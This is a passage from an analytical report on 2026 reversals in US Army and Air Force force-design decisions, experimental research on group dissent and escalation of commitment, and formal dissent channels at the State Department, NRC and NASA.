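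Driscoll appeared not to know that a review was coming. Three days after Hegseth's remarks he told the House Armed Services Committee, "I don't know all the depth of what was implied." An official said in Defense One's *One year in, Army’s transformation efforts are under fire* that Hegseth's office had not contacted the Army about changes. The following week LaNeve confirmed that the Army, which had already disbanded the seven squadrons, was reconsidering its whole aviation plan, according to Defense Daily's *Army Relooking At Its ‘Whole Aviation Transformation’ Plan, Acting Chief Tells Lawmakers*.

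Without waiting for the review, House members drafted a defence bill that would raise the purchases to seven Black Hawks and 12 Chinooks. It would also require a report every February on the Army's choices and a briefing every March on everything the Army had phased out and how each loss had affected readiness (Defense One, *Lawmakers aim to force the Army to detail its transformation plans*, 2026).

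### The E-7 and the war with Iran

At the same hearing on 12 May, Hegseth reversed his position on the E-7 Wedgetail, an Air Force aircraft with a large radar that tracks other aircraft over long distances. The Air Force chose it in 2022 to replace the ageing E-3, and in 2024 gave Boeing $2.5 billion to build two prototypes, the first of a planned 26. In June 2025 Hegseth cited the E-7 as an example of systems that either could not survive on a modern battlefield or gave no advantage there (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon May Abandon Wedgetail Buy in Favor of Navy’s Hawkeye, Satellites*). He expected satellites to take over much of its work.

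Six former Air Force chiefs of staff and nine other retired four-star generals called on Congress to save the E-7. Congress required the Pentagon to put $1.1 billion into finishing the prototypes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Relents, Seeks Funds for E-7 Wedgetail*. The Pentagon left the E-7 out of its 2027 request as well, but Hegseth told the House appropriators in May that he had asked the White House to restore the money. He said that favouring satellites over the E-7 had reflected "the divest-to-invest mindset", a habit from years of tight budgets that the department had shed.

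The war with Iran had meanwhile heavily damaged one of the few remaining E-3s, and the Air Force had lost some of its ageing tankers. In Defense One's *In reversal, Hegseth now backs E-7 radar plane* (2026), former military leaders said the losses made replacing the E-3 more urgent. That view favours people who want to keep proven kinds of aircraft, but the damage could also support Hegseth's earlier view that radar planes are too vulnerable. If the E-3 was parked when it was hit, the attack is evidence about air bases more than about whether radar planes can survive in flight. Iran also had nothing like China's fleet or air force, so the war is weak evidence about fighting in the Pacific islands. Hegseth explained his change of mind by citing budgets and gaps that the military needed to fill now, and did not mention the damaged E-3.

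He could reverse the decision cheaply because Congress had kept the project going. Boeing was still building prototypes, and Australia, South Korea and Turkey already flew versions of the aircraft. The $1.1 billion had kept open the option to buy the aircraft, something the United States failed to do with the F-22. The retired Air Force generals also timed their objections better than the retired Marines, who went public too late to save the tanks.

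The Army kept the same mindset. An official told Defense One in May that service leaders had orders to "tighten their belts" and were spending the helicopter money on munitions, drones and cyber capabilities.

### The drone battalion

In November 2025 the Army told an infantry unit in Europe to learn from Ukraine's drone forces and test how a dedicated drone battalion might operate, according to Military Times (2026). The battalion, which had about 600 soldiers and was part of the 173rd Airborne Brigade, held its activation ceremony in Germany in January. In August LaNeve ordered it to return to ordinary airborne infantry work once an exercise ended in September. DroneXL (2026) described the order as part of a back-to-basics push and noted that the Army had set no end date when it created the unit.

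Sampson (2026) reported in *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit* that Senators Jeanne Shaheen, Thom Tillis and Angus King and Representative Michael Turner, two of them Republicans, asked the Army to explain the battalion's closure. They feared it would limit what the Army could learn from Ukraine.

The closure may not mean that the Army has rejected George's ideas. Fortune (2026) noted that he wanted regular soldiers to have drones, not just specialised units, and the Army says the battalion's findings will guide later experiments. The Army may have learned what it needed to know in ten months, or it may have ended the trial because a new chief had other priorities. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Army did not say at the start how long the trial would run or what result would justify keeping the unit. The closure is easy to reverse, because the soldiers remain in the Army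 and many will keep some of what they learned.

### Where the plan stood by December

*The Army Azimuth* (LaNeve, 2026), a statement of priorities from August, put the fundamentals of soldiering first and new technology alongside them. In October the Army wrote in *How the Army Fights* that it was still "choosing to divest legacy equipment and formations" and putting the money into fewer, more powerful capabilities, five months after Hegseth had announced that this mindset was gone. That month LaNeve assured arms companies that the Army was "not walking away from modernization" and renamed the command that designs the future force the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Sampson, 2026, *LaNeve to industry*). In late November, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026), an Army advisory brigade was using an exercise in Hawaii to work out its role under the new guidance.

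Driscoll and LaNeve had told senators in May that the Army risked transforming too slowly and "transforming in the wrong places". They accepted that the Army still needed strong combined arms to take and hold ground, and they listed the new tank among the plan's successes. On tanks and combined arms, the Army had settled closer to the retired Marine generals than to Berger.

### Learning or politics

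The clearest sign of learning would be a reversal that followed a published test, as when the Marines enlarged their infantry battalions. None of the Army's or the Air Force's reversals in 2026 came with such a test. Hegseth explained the E-7 reversal by saying that money had become less scarce. That is a respectable reason, since much of the case for cutting existing forces first comes from a fixed budget, and the administration was asking for $1.5 trillion. But it implies that he had not learned anything new about radar aircraft. The reversal also brought him closer to the views of the people who decide his budget, since seven months earlier the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) had blamed an "ill-advised" strategy of cutting first for some of the Air Force's readiness gaps.

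The Army's defenders attribute the resistance to local interests. The anonymous official who spoke to Defense One said members of Congress had been very supportive "until it potentially impacted a parochial interest". This explanation has some support, since DeLauro represents the district where Black Hawks are built, and Congress's additions were mostly aircraft, whose factories employ voters in particular districts.

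Protectionism doesn't explain the whole dispute, though. The committees accepted most of the cuts, including cuts to vehicles built by some lawmakers' constituents. Lawmakers asked for the Army's analysis within weeks of the announcement, and the Congressional Research Service, which has no constituents, found the same things missing. Closing a helicopter line is also a military problem if the Army later needs more helicopters. The protest over closing the drone battalion concerned a unit in Germany, so no base in the protesters' states was at risk. The Army could have tested the charge of protectionism by publishing its analysis, because lawmakers who still objected would have had to explain what was wrong with it.

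## Experiments on dissent in groups

Critics of Force Design and of the Army's transformation plan complained that leaders had decided without properly hearing people who disagreed. They assumed that a group decides better when someone disagrees. Psychologists and management researchers have tested that assumption since the 1970s, mostly by giving students an invented problem to work on for an hour or two. Choosing a pilot for an imaginary airline is very different from deciding to give up tanks. But researchers can give many similar groups the same problem and vary how much the members disagree, which historians can't do.

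### Pooling what each member knows

In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus designed a task, known as a hidden profile, in which a group together held enough information to find the best option, but no member could identify it alone. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose correctly, compared with 18 percent when it was divided among them. Groups spend most of their time on facts that everyone knows, because more people can bring them up, and members tend to repeat facts that support the choice they already favored. A military service's headquarters has a similar problem, since the logistics staff, regional commanders and tank officers each know things that the others don't.

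*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) is the most careful test of whether disagreement helps. Students in Munich acted as an airline's hiring committee and chose one of four pilots. Each student received one of three versions of an information sheet. On each version, candidate C had three good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and two bad. The three versions combined showed that C had seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student studied a sheet for 25 minutes, gave it back and wrote down a preferred candidate. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members had either the same preference or different ones.

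| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had the full information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, but the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of the 28 groups that agreed had found the right pilot. The evidence that having one correct member helped is much stronger. However, the researchers could not randomly assign who that member would be, and students who picked the best pilot from a misleading sheet may have been unusually good at the task.

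The recordings show why the groups that agreed did so badly. They talked for about 15 minutes, against 26 for the others, and mentioned 54 percent of the available facts instead of 71 percent. In one group, the members all named the same candidate and stopped without exchanging any facts. Having one dissenter helped a group as much as having three members with three different opinions.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Stasser and Titus found that groups with two camps chose the best option no more often than groups that agreed (12 percent against 24), but in most of their groups the members' opinions did not divide as intended. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, half of the groups whose members all disagreed found the best option, compared with 5 percent of those with a lone dissenter. That task had only three options, so a group whose members all disagreed always included someone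 who was right. Together, the studies give good evidence that a dissenter who is right helps a lot, and weaker evidence that a mistaken one helps too.

Group members also need a reason to share what they know. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera compared groups whose members cooperated with groups whose members competed. The competitors held back facts that only they knew, were slower to give up their first preference, and made worse decisions. A tank officer and a missile officer on the same planning team are competing for the same money, so including both may not be enough to get them to share what they know.

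### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

If nobody on a planning team disagrees, its leader can appoint a critic. The Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an appointed critic, or devil's advocate, works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant read opinions on a compensation case that she believed came from other people, but the researchers had written them all beforehand. Two of these people agreed with her that the payment should be low. In some versions a third person, B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed that B was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

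B made the same arguments as a devil's advocate and as a sincere dissenter, so any difference had to come from what participants believed about B. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had read a devil's advocate mainly came up with more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent led people to think more widely.

In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and rated the solutions that participants proposed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even the advocate who believed the argument had less effect when everyone knew it was assigned. People may treat an assigned objection as a formality to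 sit through. However, Nemeth's experiments measured ideas, and a group with more ideas does not always make a better choice.

Appointed critics still seem to be better than none. Management researchers have compared three ways of running a meeting. In devil's advocacy, one part of the group attacks the plan that another part proposes. In structured debate, or dialectical inquiry, two subgroups argue for opposing plans based on opposing assumptions. In a consensus meeting, the members talk until everyone can accept a decision. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested all three on business students working through a company case. Both adversarial methods produced better recommendations than consensus did, and structured debate was best at bringing out hidden assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again. *Experiential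 Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and the adversarial methods again did better.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the published experiments found that devil's advocacy reliably beat following a single expert's recommendation. The advantage of structured debate was less consistent. Other studies differ on which of the two methods works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found with 25 groups that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, found that structured debate gave the best long-term planning and that participants liked it most. Given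 these mixed results, an organisation could reasonably choose whichever method its staff will tolerate.

Group members' tolerance for one another matters because they have to carry out the decision together. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate chose better than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the choice harder to carry out. Unlike the students in the experiment, officers who have attacked each other's plans may have to work together for years.

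### Escalation of commitment

Leaders also have to decide what to do when an earlier choice turns out badly. Barry Staw studied this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a senior finance executive at a company with falling income. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for development, and the others were told that someone else had chosen. Everyone then read how the divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million, while students in the other conditions gave the previously chosen division about $9 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment. He thought the students were trying to justify their first decision, since cutting the division off would have meant admitting a mistake.

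Staw's original result has not held up well, which weakens the case for applying it to a general who has staked a career on a new concept. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave Staw's case to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing well, whether or not they had chosen it. The study omitted a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice, which may have made them more attached to it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reproduced part of Staw's result, as people who had made the first choice did invest more in it. But participants invested more after good news than after bad, the opposite of what Staw found. Responsibility also made no more difference after a failure than after a success, so the experiment gave no sign that failure made people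 cling harder to their own choices.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) had pooled some 35 years of research and found that responsibility for the first decision did increase commitment on average. Journals have tended to prefer positive results, so that average may be too high. The studies also rarely involve real consequences, as *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out. One exception is *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), which used the standard methods of experimental economics. Its participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. Military leaders are usually in that position, so the effect may be stronger in a headquarters than the recent replications suggest, though nobody has measured it there.

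*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four experiments on how people handle evidence when an earlier choice is failing. Participants responsible for the choice looked for unfavourable information as readily as the others, but gave more weight to information that supported carrying on. A service chief could therefore order honest studies, read all of them, and still dismiss the critical ones in good faith. British tank enthusiasts of the 1920s treated the results of their trials in much the same way.

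The usual advice is to let someone else make the next decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation in 1989 and found that the evidence supported it under some conditions. Much may depend on who takes over. *Vicarious entrapment* describes how a new decision-maker who feels close to the previous one can escalate that person's commitments. General Eric Smith, Berger's former deputy, might have been expected to do this, yet he cut one of the planned littoral regiments. One case proves little, but it suggests that a loyal successor can change course.

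Another popular remedy is to judge managers by how carefully they decide rather than by how things turn out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one attempt to reproduce the original evidence for this, and it failed.

Leaders may also have good personal reasons to persist. Umphres (2020) asked 2,754 American adults to rate decision-makers who had already put money into a project. They rated those who put in more money as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. If the people who promote generals think the same way, generals who admit a mistake hurt their chances of promotion.

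Both sides in a dispute over divestment can accuse each other of escalation of commitment. Critics can accuse a commandant who keeps funding delayed missiles, and reformers can accuse officers who want to keep modernising an old tank. The experiments cannot settle such arguments. Nobody can calculate the right amount to invest, so most experiments compare people who made the first choice with people who didn't. That comparison can show that responsibility for the first choice changes later decisions, but not that persisting is a mistake.

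### Groupthink as a hypothesis

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the Yale psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain decisions such as the American choice to back the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. He argued that a close-knit group under pressure, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who makes his preference clear, starts to value agreement more than testing the plan. He recommended that leaders hold back their own views at first and appoint devil's advocates. Because Janis chose his cases knowing how they ended, they could suggest the theory but not confirm it.

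Later tests have supported parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a problem to solve and trained their leaders to be either open or directive. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts they had. Closeness among the members made no difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared Janis's cases with historians' accounts and mostly agreed with him about which groups had sought agreement too eagerly. They could trace this to faults in how the groups were organised and led, but not to closeness or outside pressure. In the same year, Marlene Turner and colleagues published experiments that did support Janis on closeness, in which groups solved problems worst when the members felt both close to one another and under threat.

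Many other tests rely on memory. Researchers ask members or observers how much debate there was, and people who know that a decision failed may recall less debate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and add that such studies can hardly show what caused what.

The theory's best-supported claims are about leaders and procedure, and Force Design partly fits them. Berger kept his planning team small and gave it a single design. These choices are better reasons for concern than Marines' well-known loyalty to one another, but they don't show that the design was wrong, since a group can reach a good plan by a poor process.

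### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The students in Munich received €9 each and a chance to win a CD voucher. They mostly worked with people they would not have to see again, and no one's career depended on agreeing with the person in charge. The percentages in these experiments therefore can't be used to predict how often a general staff or a board of directors will make a good decision.

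The habit of discussing what everyone already knows probably carries over from the experiments to military staffs, and rank should make it worse, because junior staff have more to lose by bringing up an awkward fact. A chief can easily counter this by asking each adviser for a written opinion before the meeting and before giving his own, and by inviting people from the units he plans to cut. Commanders who used the Marines' law enforcement and engineer units could probably have warned the planners in 2019 against cutting so many of them.

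Disagreement can only bring out what the members already know, however. The three sheets in the pilot experiment together held enough information to find the right answer. But nobody in the Marine Corps or among its critics knew whether small island units would survive Chinese missiles, and debate could not have settled the question. A sincere opponent on the planning team would have been most useful for working out what the Corps would lose if the concept failed, but the Corps still needed trials to learn whether it would fail.

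The preference for sincere over appointed critics is harder to apply. Sincere dissenters in Nemeth's experiments risked nothing, but an officer or manager who attacks the chief's plan may damage their career. An official assignment gives the critic some protection, and a weaker effect may be acceptable if the objection would otherwise go unheard. A chief should probably prefer a sincere critic with no promotion to lose, if one is available. General Kernan did this when he picked Van Riper, who was already retired, to command the opposing side in Millennium Challenge.

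Dissent added about eleven minutes of discussion in the Munich groups, but the experiments don't measure the risk of leaks. A dissenter on Berger's planning team could have alerted Congress, and one in a company might talk to a journalist or a competitor. The experiments therefore can't show whether Berger was wrong to keep the team small. Nearly all the experiments on dissent also concern disagreement before a group decides. The retired Marine generals went public long after the decision, and laboratory research provides very little evidence on whether a campaign like theirs improves anything.

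## Formal dissent channels in government: rules and record

Unlike the students in the dissent experiments, government employees who lose an argument usually go on working there, and have to decide whether to carry out the decision or keep fighting it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who dislike what their organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them put off leaving and go on arguing.

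Voice in a government can mean arguing inside the office, using a dissent channel, telling the legislature or going to the press. Exit can range from asking for a transfer to resigning publicly. Under the State Department's rules on clearing proposals, the office making a proposal must send an objecting office's memorandum up with it, so that the disagreement reaches the person who decides.

Hirschman thought objections carried more weight when managers believed the objector might leave. But if the most critical people leave at the first disappointment, nobody is left to argue. He also noticed that an organisation can make its critics easy to ignore by giving them a recognised role. President Johnson's circle had recognised doubters about the Vietnam War, and their objections could be discounted because everyone knew in advance what they would say. A formal channel could make its users' objections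 just as easy to dismiss.

American law protects federal employees who disclose law-breaking, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. It generally does not protect those who leak a lawful policy because they think it is foolish, so an engineer who reports a cracked pipe has more legal protection than a diplomat who tells a reporter that a war will fail.

The table compares the formal dissent procedures at the State Department, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants.

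| | State Department | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who are US citizens, but not contractors or retirees | Employees, and contractors once a position is final | People working on a programme |
| Who answers | The Policy Planning Staff | The responsible manager, or a senior manager advised by a panel | The next manager up |
| Deadline, in working days | 2 to acknowledge, normally 30–60 to reply | 11–15 for a draft, 11–21 for a final position | None fixed |
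| Does the decision wait? | No | Normally for a draft, but not for a final position | If possible, but a manager may go ahead at risk |
| Appeal | None on the substance | To the head of the staff | Level by level to the administrator |
| Protection | Ban on reprisal, and on negative comments in evaluations | Ban on retaliation, and a separate right to go to the inspector general or Congress | Written record of the dissent, and whistleblower law |

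### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In the spring of 1970, twenty Foreign Service officers signed a letter to Secretary of State William Rogers condemning the invasion of Cambodia. President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire them, but the official did not. The next February, the State Department told its officers that they could dissent "without fear of pressure or penalty", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). The chair of the Open Forum, a group inside the department for alternative ideas, objected that the procedures did not require the department to act on a dissent. In April 1972, the department created the Dissent Channel and made the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house advisers, responsible for acting on the messages. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) concluded that the Nixon administration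 had oversold the channel to the press as a way for ordinary diplomats to influence policy.

*Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's manual, sets out the procedure. Employees are supposed to try the ordinary routes first, then send a signed telegram or memorandum, which no one has to clear. An ambassador who receives one must forward it promptly, even if they disagree with it. The Policy Planning Staff immediately sends copies to the secretary, three other senior officials and the Open Forum's chair. It also drafts the reply, which the chair checks. The staff can reject messages about personnel or management. Officials who retaliate against an author or reveal the author's identity risk suspension or dismissal.

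Diplomats seldom use the channel. The department's retired files hold 404 messages, and The Foreign Service Journal gives an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017. At 2017 staffing levels, that is about one message a year for every 2,800 American employees. Use peaked at 33 messages in 1977 and fell sharply under President Reagan. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, reported at the time, found many officers who said they were afraid to use the channel. Five messages had come in the previous year. The head of personnel suggested that the decline might be a success, and the numbers alone can't show whether fear or success explains it.

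It is hard to tell whether the messages change policy, because the department keeps them secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) examined the few that had become public and concluded that they rarely affected policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in East Pakistan, and twenty of his staff protested American silence over mass killings there. The administration did not change course, and within months of the promise that dissenters had nothing to fear, it pressed Rogers to bring Blood back to Washington. Messages against the Iraq war in 2003 and 2004, Syria policy in 2016 and the first travel ban in 2017 also failed. The one exception the report found was a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement. That message had leaked, so its effect may have come from the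 publicity.

Department officials who had access to the files describe a better record in The Foreign Service Journal. They report that dissents have prompted policy reviews and shifted timetables, and that dissenters have met the secretary. These officials have an interest in defending the channel, and outsiders can't check the classified cases. Still, one would expect private dissents to achieve small changes like these, and such successes would not show up among the leaked dissents.

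On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urging a faster evacuation. The Taliban took the city 23 working days later, on 15 August, so a reply could have met the State Department's deadline and still arrived after the city fell. Secretary Antony Blinken told senators that year that he had factored what he read and heard into his actions, according to The Foreign Service Journal. Congress then demanded the cable. In April 2023, a piece listed on Just Security's *US Foreign Service* page argued that the department should hand it over. The department resisted because officers might write less frankly if politicians could read their dissents, but it eventually let senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee read a redacted copy.

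Dissents have become harder to keep secret as they have gathered more signatures. Nearly 1,000 employees reportedly signed the message against the travel ban, and it leaked almost at once. White House press secretary Sean Spicer responded that officials who objected should "get with the program or they can go". The Nation's *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel* called this a thinly veiled threat. A long list of names shows how widely staff share an objection, but it also makes the message more like a petition than confidential advice.

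### The channel since 2025

Ten officers from the department and its aid agency, USAID, sent a cable through the channel in 2025 opposing the dismantling of USAID. The administration dismantled it anyway. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the diplomats' union gave the ten an award for constructive dissent, and one of them complained that the secretary of state had publicly denied the cable existed.

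The State Department's dissent channel still exists in the rules, and one partly revised in January 2026 exempts dissent messages from the review that public statements go through. But in April 2025 the department replaced its manual's descriptions of the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum with a note that they were under review, according to its *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025). It did the same for many other offices, so this is weak evidence of hostility to dissent. Stronger evidence is a New York Times report, relayed by AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, that training for new employees no longer mentions the channel.

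Surveys also suggest that diplomats are more afraid to speak. The American Foreign Service Association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) surveyed more than 2,100 serving members. Of those reconsidering their careers, 41 percent cited fear of being personally targeted. Evaluations now rate employees on "fidelity", which 77 percent of respondents called a major or moderate concern. The old rule against punishing dissent in evaluations gives little protection if a supervisor can give a low fidelity score without mentioning the dissent. The association is the diplomats' union and its members chose whether to respond, so the percentages probably overstate the worry across the service. Its second survey, *Trust Is Gone* (2026), came out this December. Nearly nine in ten respondents said changes since January 2025 had hindered their work, and the association's president thanked those who had "worried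 about speaking up at all".

### The nuclear regulator

The NRC has separate procedures for objecting before and after a decision. An employee who has to approve a draft can file a non-concurrence, which is a refusal with written reasons. The responsible manager answers the objection before signing. After the agency adopts a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion, which NRC (2015) defines as a "conscientious expression" of a contrary judgment. A senior manager appoints a small panel of specialists, and the filer can suggest candidates. The panel studies the question and writes a report, the manager decides, and the filer can appeal.

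Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, used these procedures to object to the agency's criteria for repairing cracked tubes in reactors' steam generators. He began in the early 1990s, and the agency's outside advisory committee did not report on his case until 2001. The committee thought several of his points deserved more research but did not ask the agency to abandon the criteria.

Management also has a good deal of control over the panels. After an emergency generator failed at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the owner asked for permission to keep running the reactor without it, first for up to 21 days and then for up to 62. The NRC agreed, and one of its officials, Troy Pruett, objected. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, a longstanding critic of the agency complains that management chose three members of the panel and took only one from Pruett's list. Most of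 management's choices sided with management. Pruett lost, but the panel also made 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approvals and suggested clearer guidance for split requests like this one.

In March 2026 the NRC shortened the whole process. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences had taken 59 working days on average, and that the old target for a differing professional opinion was 135, which the agency often missed. The new limits are 15 days for a non-concurrence and 21 for a differing professional opinion. Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Congress had asked for reviews in proportion to an issue's importance for safety, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes new reactors,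 had argued for the same after a workshop with former commissioners and staff.

Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said employees used the process at most about ten times a year, out of thousands of decisions. Slow reviews of so few cases can't have caused much of the delay in nuclear licensing, though each may have held up an important project. Two trials of the new process took 7.5 days on average. Both were non-concurrences, which concern a draft that colleagues already know well, so they are poor evidence that a panel could master an issue like Hopenfeld's tubes in 21 days.

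Most of the risk comes from the ranking. People often file dissents because their colleagues have underestimated a danger, so a screen that relies on those colleagues' estimate will give the most important dissents the shortest review. The agency could reduce this risk by letting the filer challenge the ranking before the review clock starts.

A recent case shows how little outsiders can learn about the results of a dissent. When NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, one employee objected to the new way of screening minor findings. The staff paper mentions the objection and the manager's answer, but both are in a non-public enclosure. In March 2026, the NRC announced revised inspections, including a change to that screening. The public can't tell whether the objection was sound or whether the agency altered its proposal in response.

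### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers never obtained them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it. Investigators found that managers had expected engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe.

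NASA gave senior engineering and safety staff a line of authority and funding separate from the managers responsible for schedules. It also added a dissent procedure to its rules for running programmes. An engineer can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides together write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They send this document to the next manager up and notify the level above that. In an emergency, they can present it orally and write it up later. The manager's decision goes to the dissenter in writing and into the project's records.

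Having the two sides write the paper together is the best feature of any of these procedures. It forces them to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about how much risk to accept, and it prevents a manager from summarising the engineer's case unfairly.

The separate line of authority had its best-known test in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery flew. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they opposed the launch because foam might still come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July. In August 2024, after weeks of argument about faulty thrusters, NASA made the cautious choice to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty. It also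 landed safely, but one safe flight does not show who judged the risk correctly in either case.

NASA's record is known mainly from cases like these, because there is no public count of its dissents comparable to the State Department's. A year after the Columbia accident, consultants who surveyed the staff found that many were still uncomfortable raising safety concerns with managers. In July 2025 nearly 300 current and former employees issued a public letter, the Voyager Declaration, and called it a formal dissent, after the agency's procedure. They protested budget cuts and warned against weakening the independent technical staff for any reason other than safety. More than half withheld their names. That month the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave for signing a similar letter, and in August the federal disaster agency did the same to about 30.

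### Disputes an agency can settle and disputes it can only hear

The NRC and NASA had run dissent channels for years when officials told Government Executive that only State and USAID employees had a platform for dissent (*State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent*, 2023). *Stifling Dissent* (2020), by the watchdog group POGO, reviewed channels at six agencies. It found that many employees thought the channels were a waste of time or feared reprisal, that some users had suffered no reprisal, and that there were few public successes. It also distinguished channels that only report a dissent from those that resolve one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has since taken up that distinction for AI.

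The State Department's channel reports dissents, while the other two resolve them, largely because people dissent about different things. Whether a pipe will crack is a factual question, and specialists who did not make the original decision can often get closer to the answer. Whether to back Pakistan against India depends on what a government wants and what it will give up to get it. In a democracy, elected leaders and their appointees have the authority to decide that. No panel of diplomats could overrule them, however expert, so the most a channel can offer is that the right person will read the dissent and give a reasoned reply.

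Many disputes contain both kinds of question. The Kabul cable opposed a policy, but its argument relied on a forecast of how long the Afghan army would last, which intelligence analysts could have reviewed within days. At Palo Verde the specialists could calculate the chance of an accident, but someone still had to decide whether that chance was acceptable. In the Marine Corps' dispute, a panel could have ruled on whether infantry battalions of 735 Marines were large enough, but not on whether the country should prepare mainly for China.

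### Officers' advice and obedience

The armed forces have no general dissent channel, but a few senior officers have something like one. If a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagrees with the chairman's advice to the president, the law requires the chairman to present the member's view as well. A member may also make recommendations to Congress after telling the secretary of defense. Everyone else advises through the chain of command. Lieutenant General George Smith sent his classified 2022 warning about the Marine cuts that way, and no rule set a deadline for a reply.

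Most writers on the subject agree that officers owe civilian leaders frank advice before a decision and obedience to lawful orders after it. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, sums up the principle by saying that civilians have a right to be wrong. H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), a history of the decisions that took the United States into Vietnam, blamed the Joint Chiefs for not telling President Johnson and Congress frankly what they thought the war would require. Many officers took the book to mean that the chiefs should have resigned, but McMaster did not argue that.

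Officers don't always accept the narrower role. In a large survey run by the Triangle Institute for Security Studies in 1998 and 1999, around half of the officers said the military should "insist" on clear goals and an exit strategy before civilian leaders used force, though they could have chosen a milder answer such as "advise".

### Resigning in protest

An officer who resigns publicly tells the country something it could not otherwise have learned, and people tend to believe it because the officer gives up a career to do so. The possibility of resignation may also give an officer's private advice more force, as Hirschman's theory would predict. General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff in 1965, reportedly set out to resign when the president refused to call up the reserves for Vietnam, but turned back because he thought he could do more by staying. He later regretted not resigning.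 Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold retired in 2002, partly over the plan to invade Iraq, but did not object publicly at the time. In 2006 he wrote in Time that he regretted not having challenged the plan more openly. In both cases the officer's silence left Congress and the public without a warning from someone who knew the plans.

The historian Richard Kohn argued the opposing view in a 2009 essay, "Always Salute, Never Resign". A general who threatens to resign is bargaining rather than advising, and a president who fears such threats will choose generals who would never make them. Troops can't resign when they dislike a war, and a commander who resigns leaves them with a successor who may be worse. Resignation also ends the officer's influence on how the policy is carried out, which may matter more than the policy itself.

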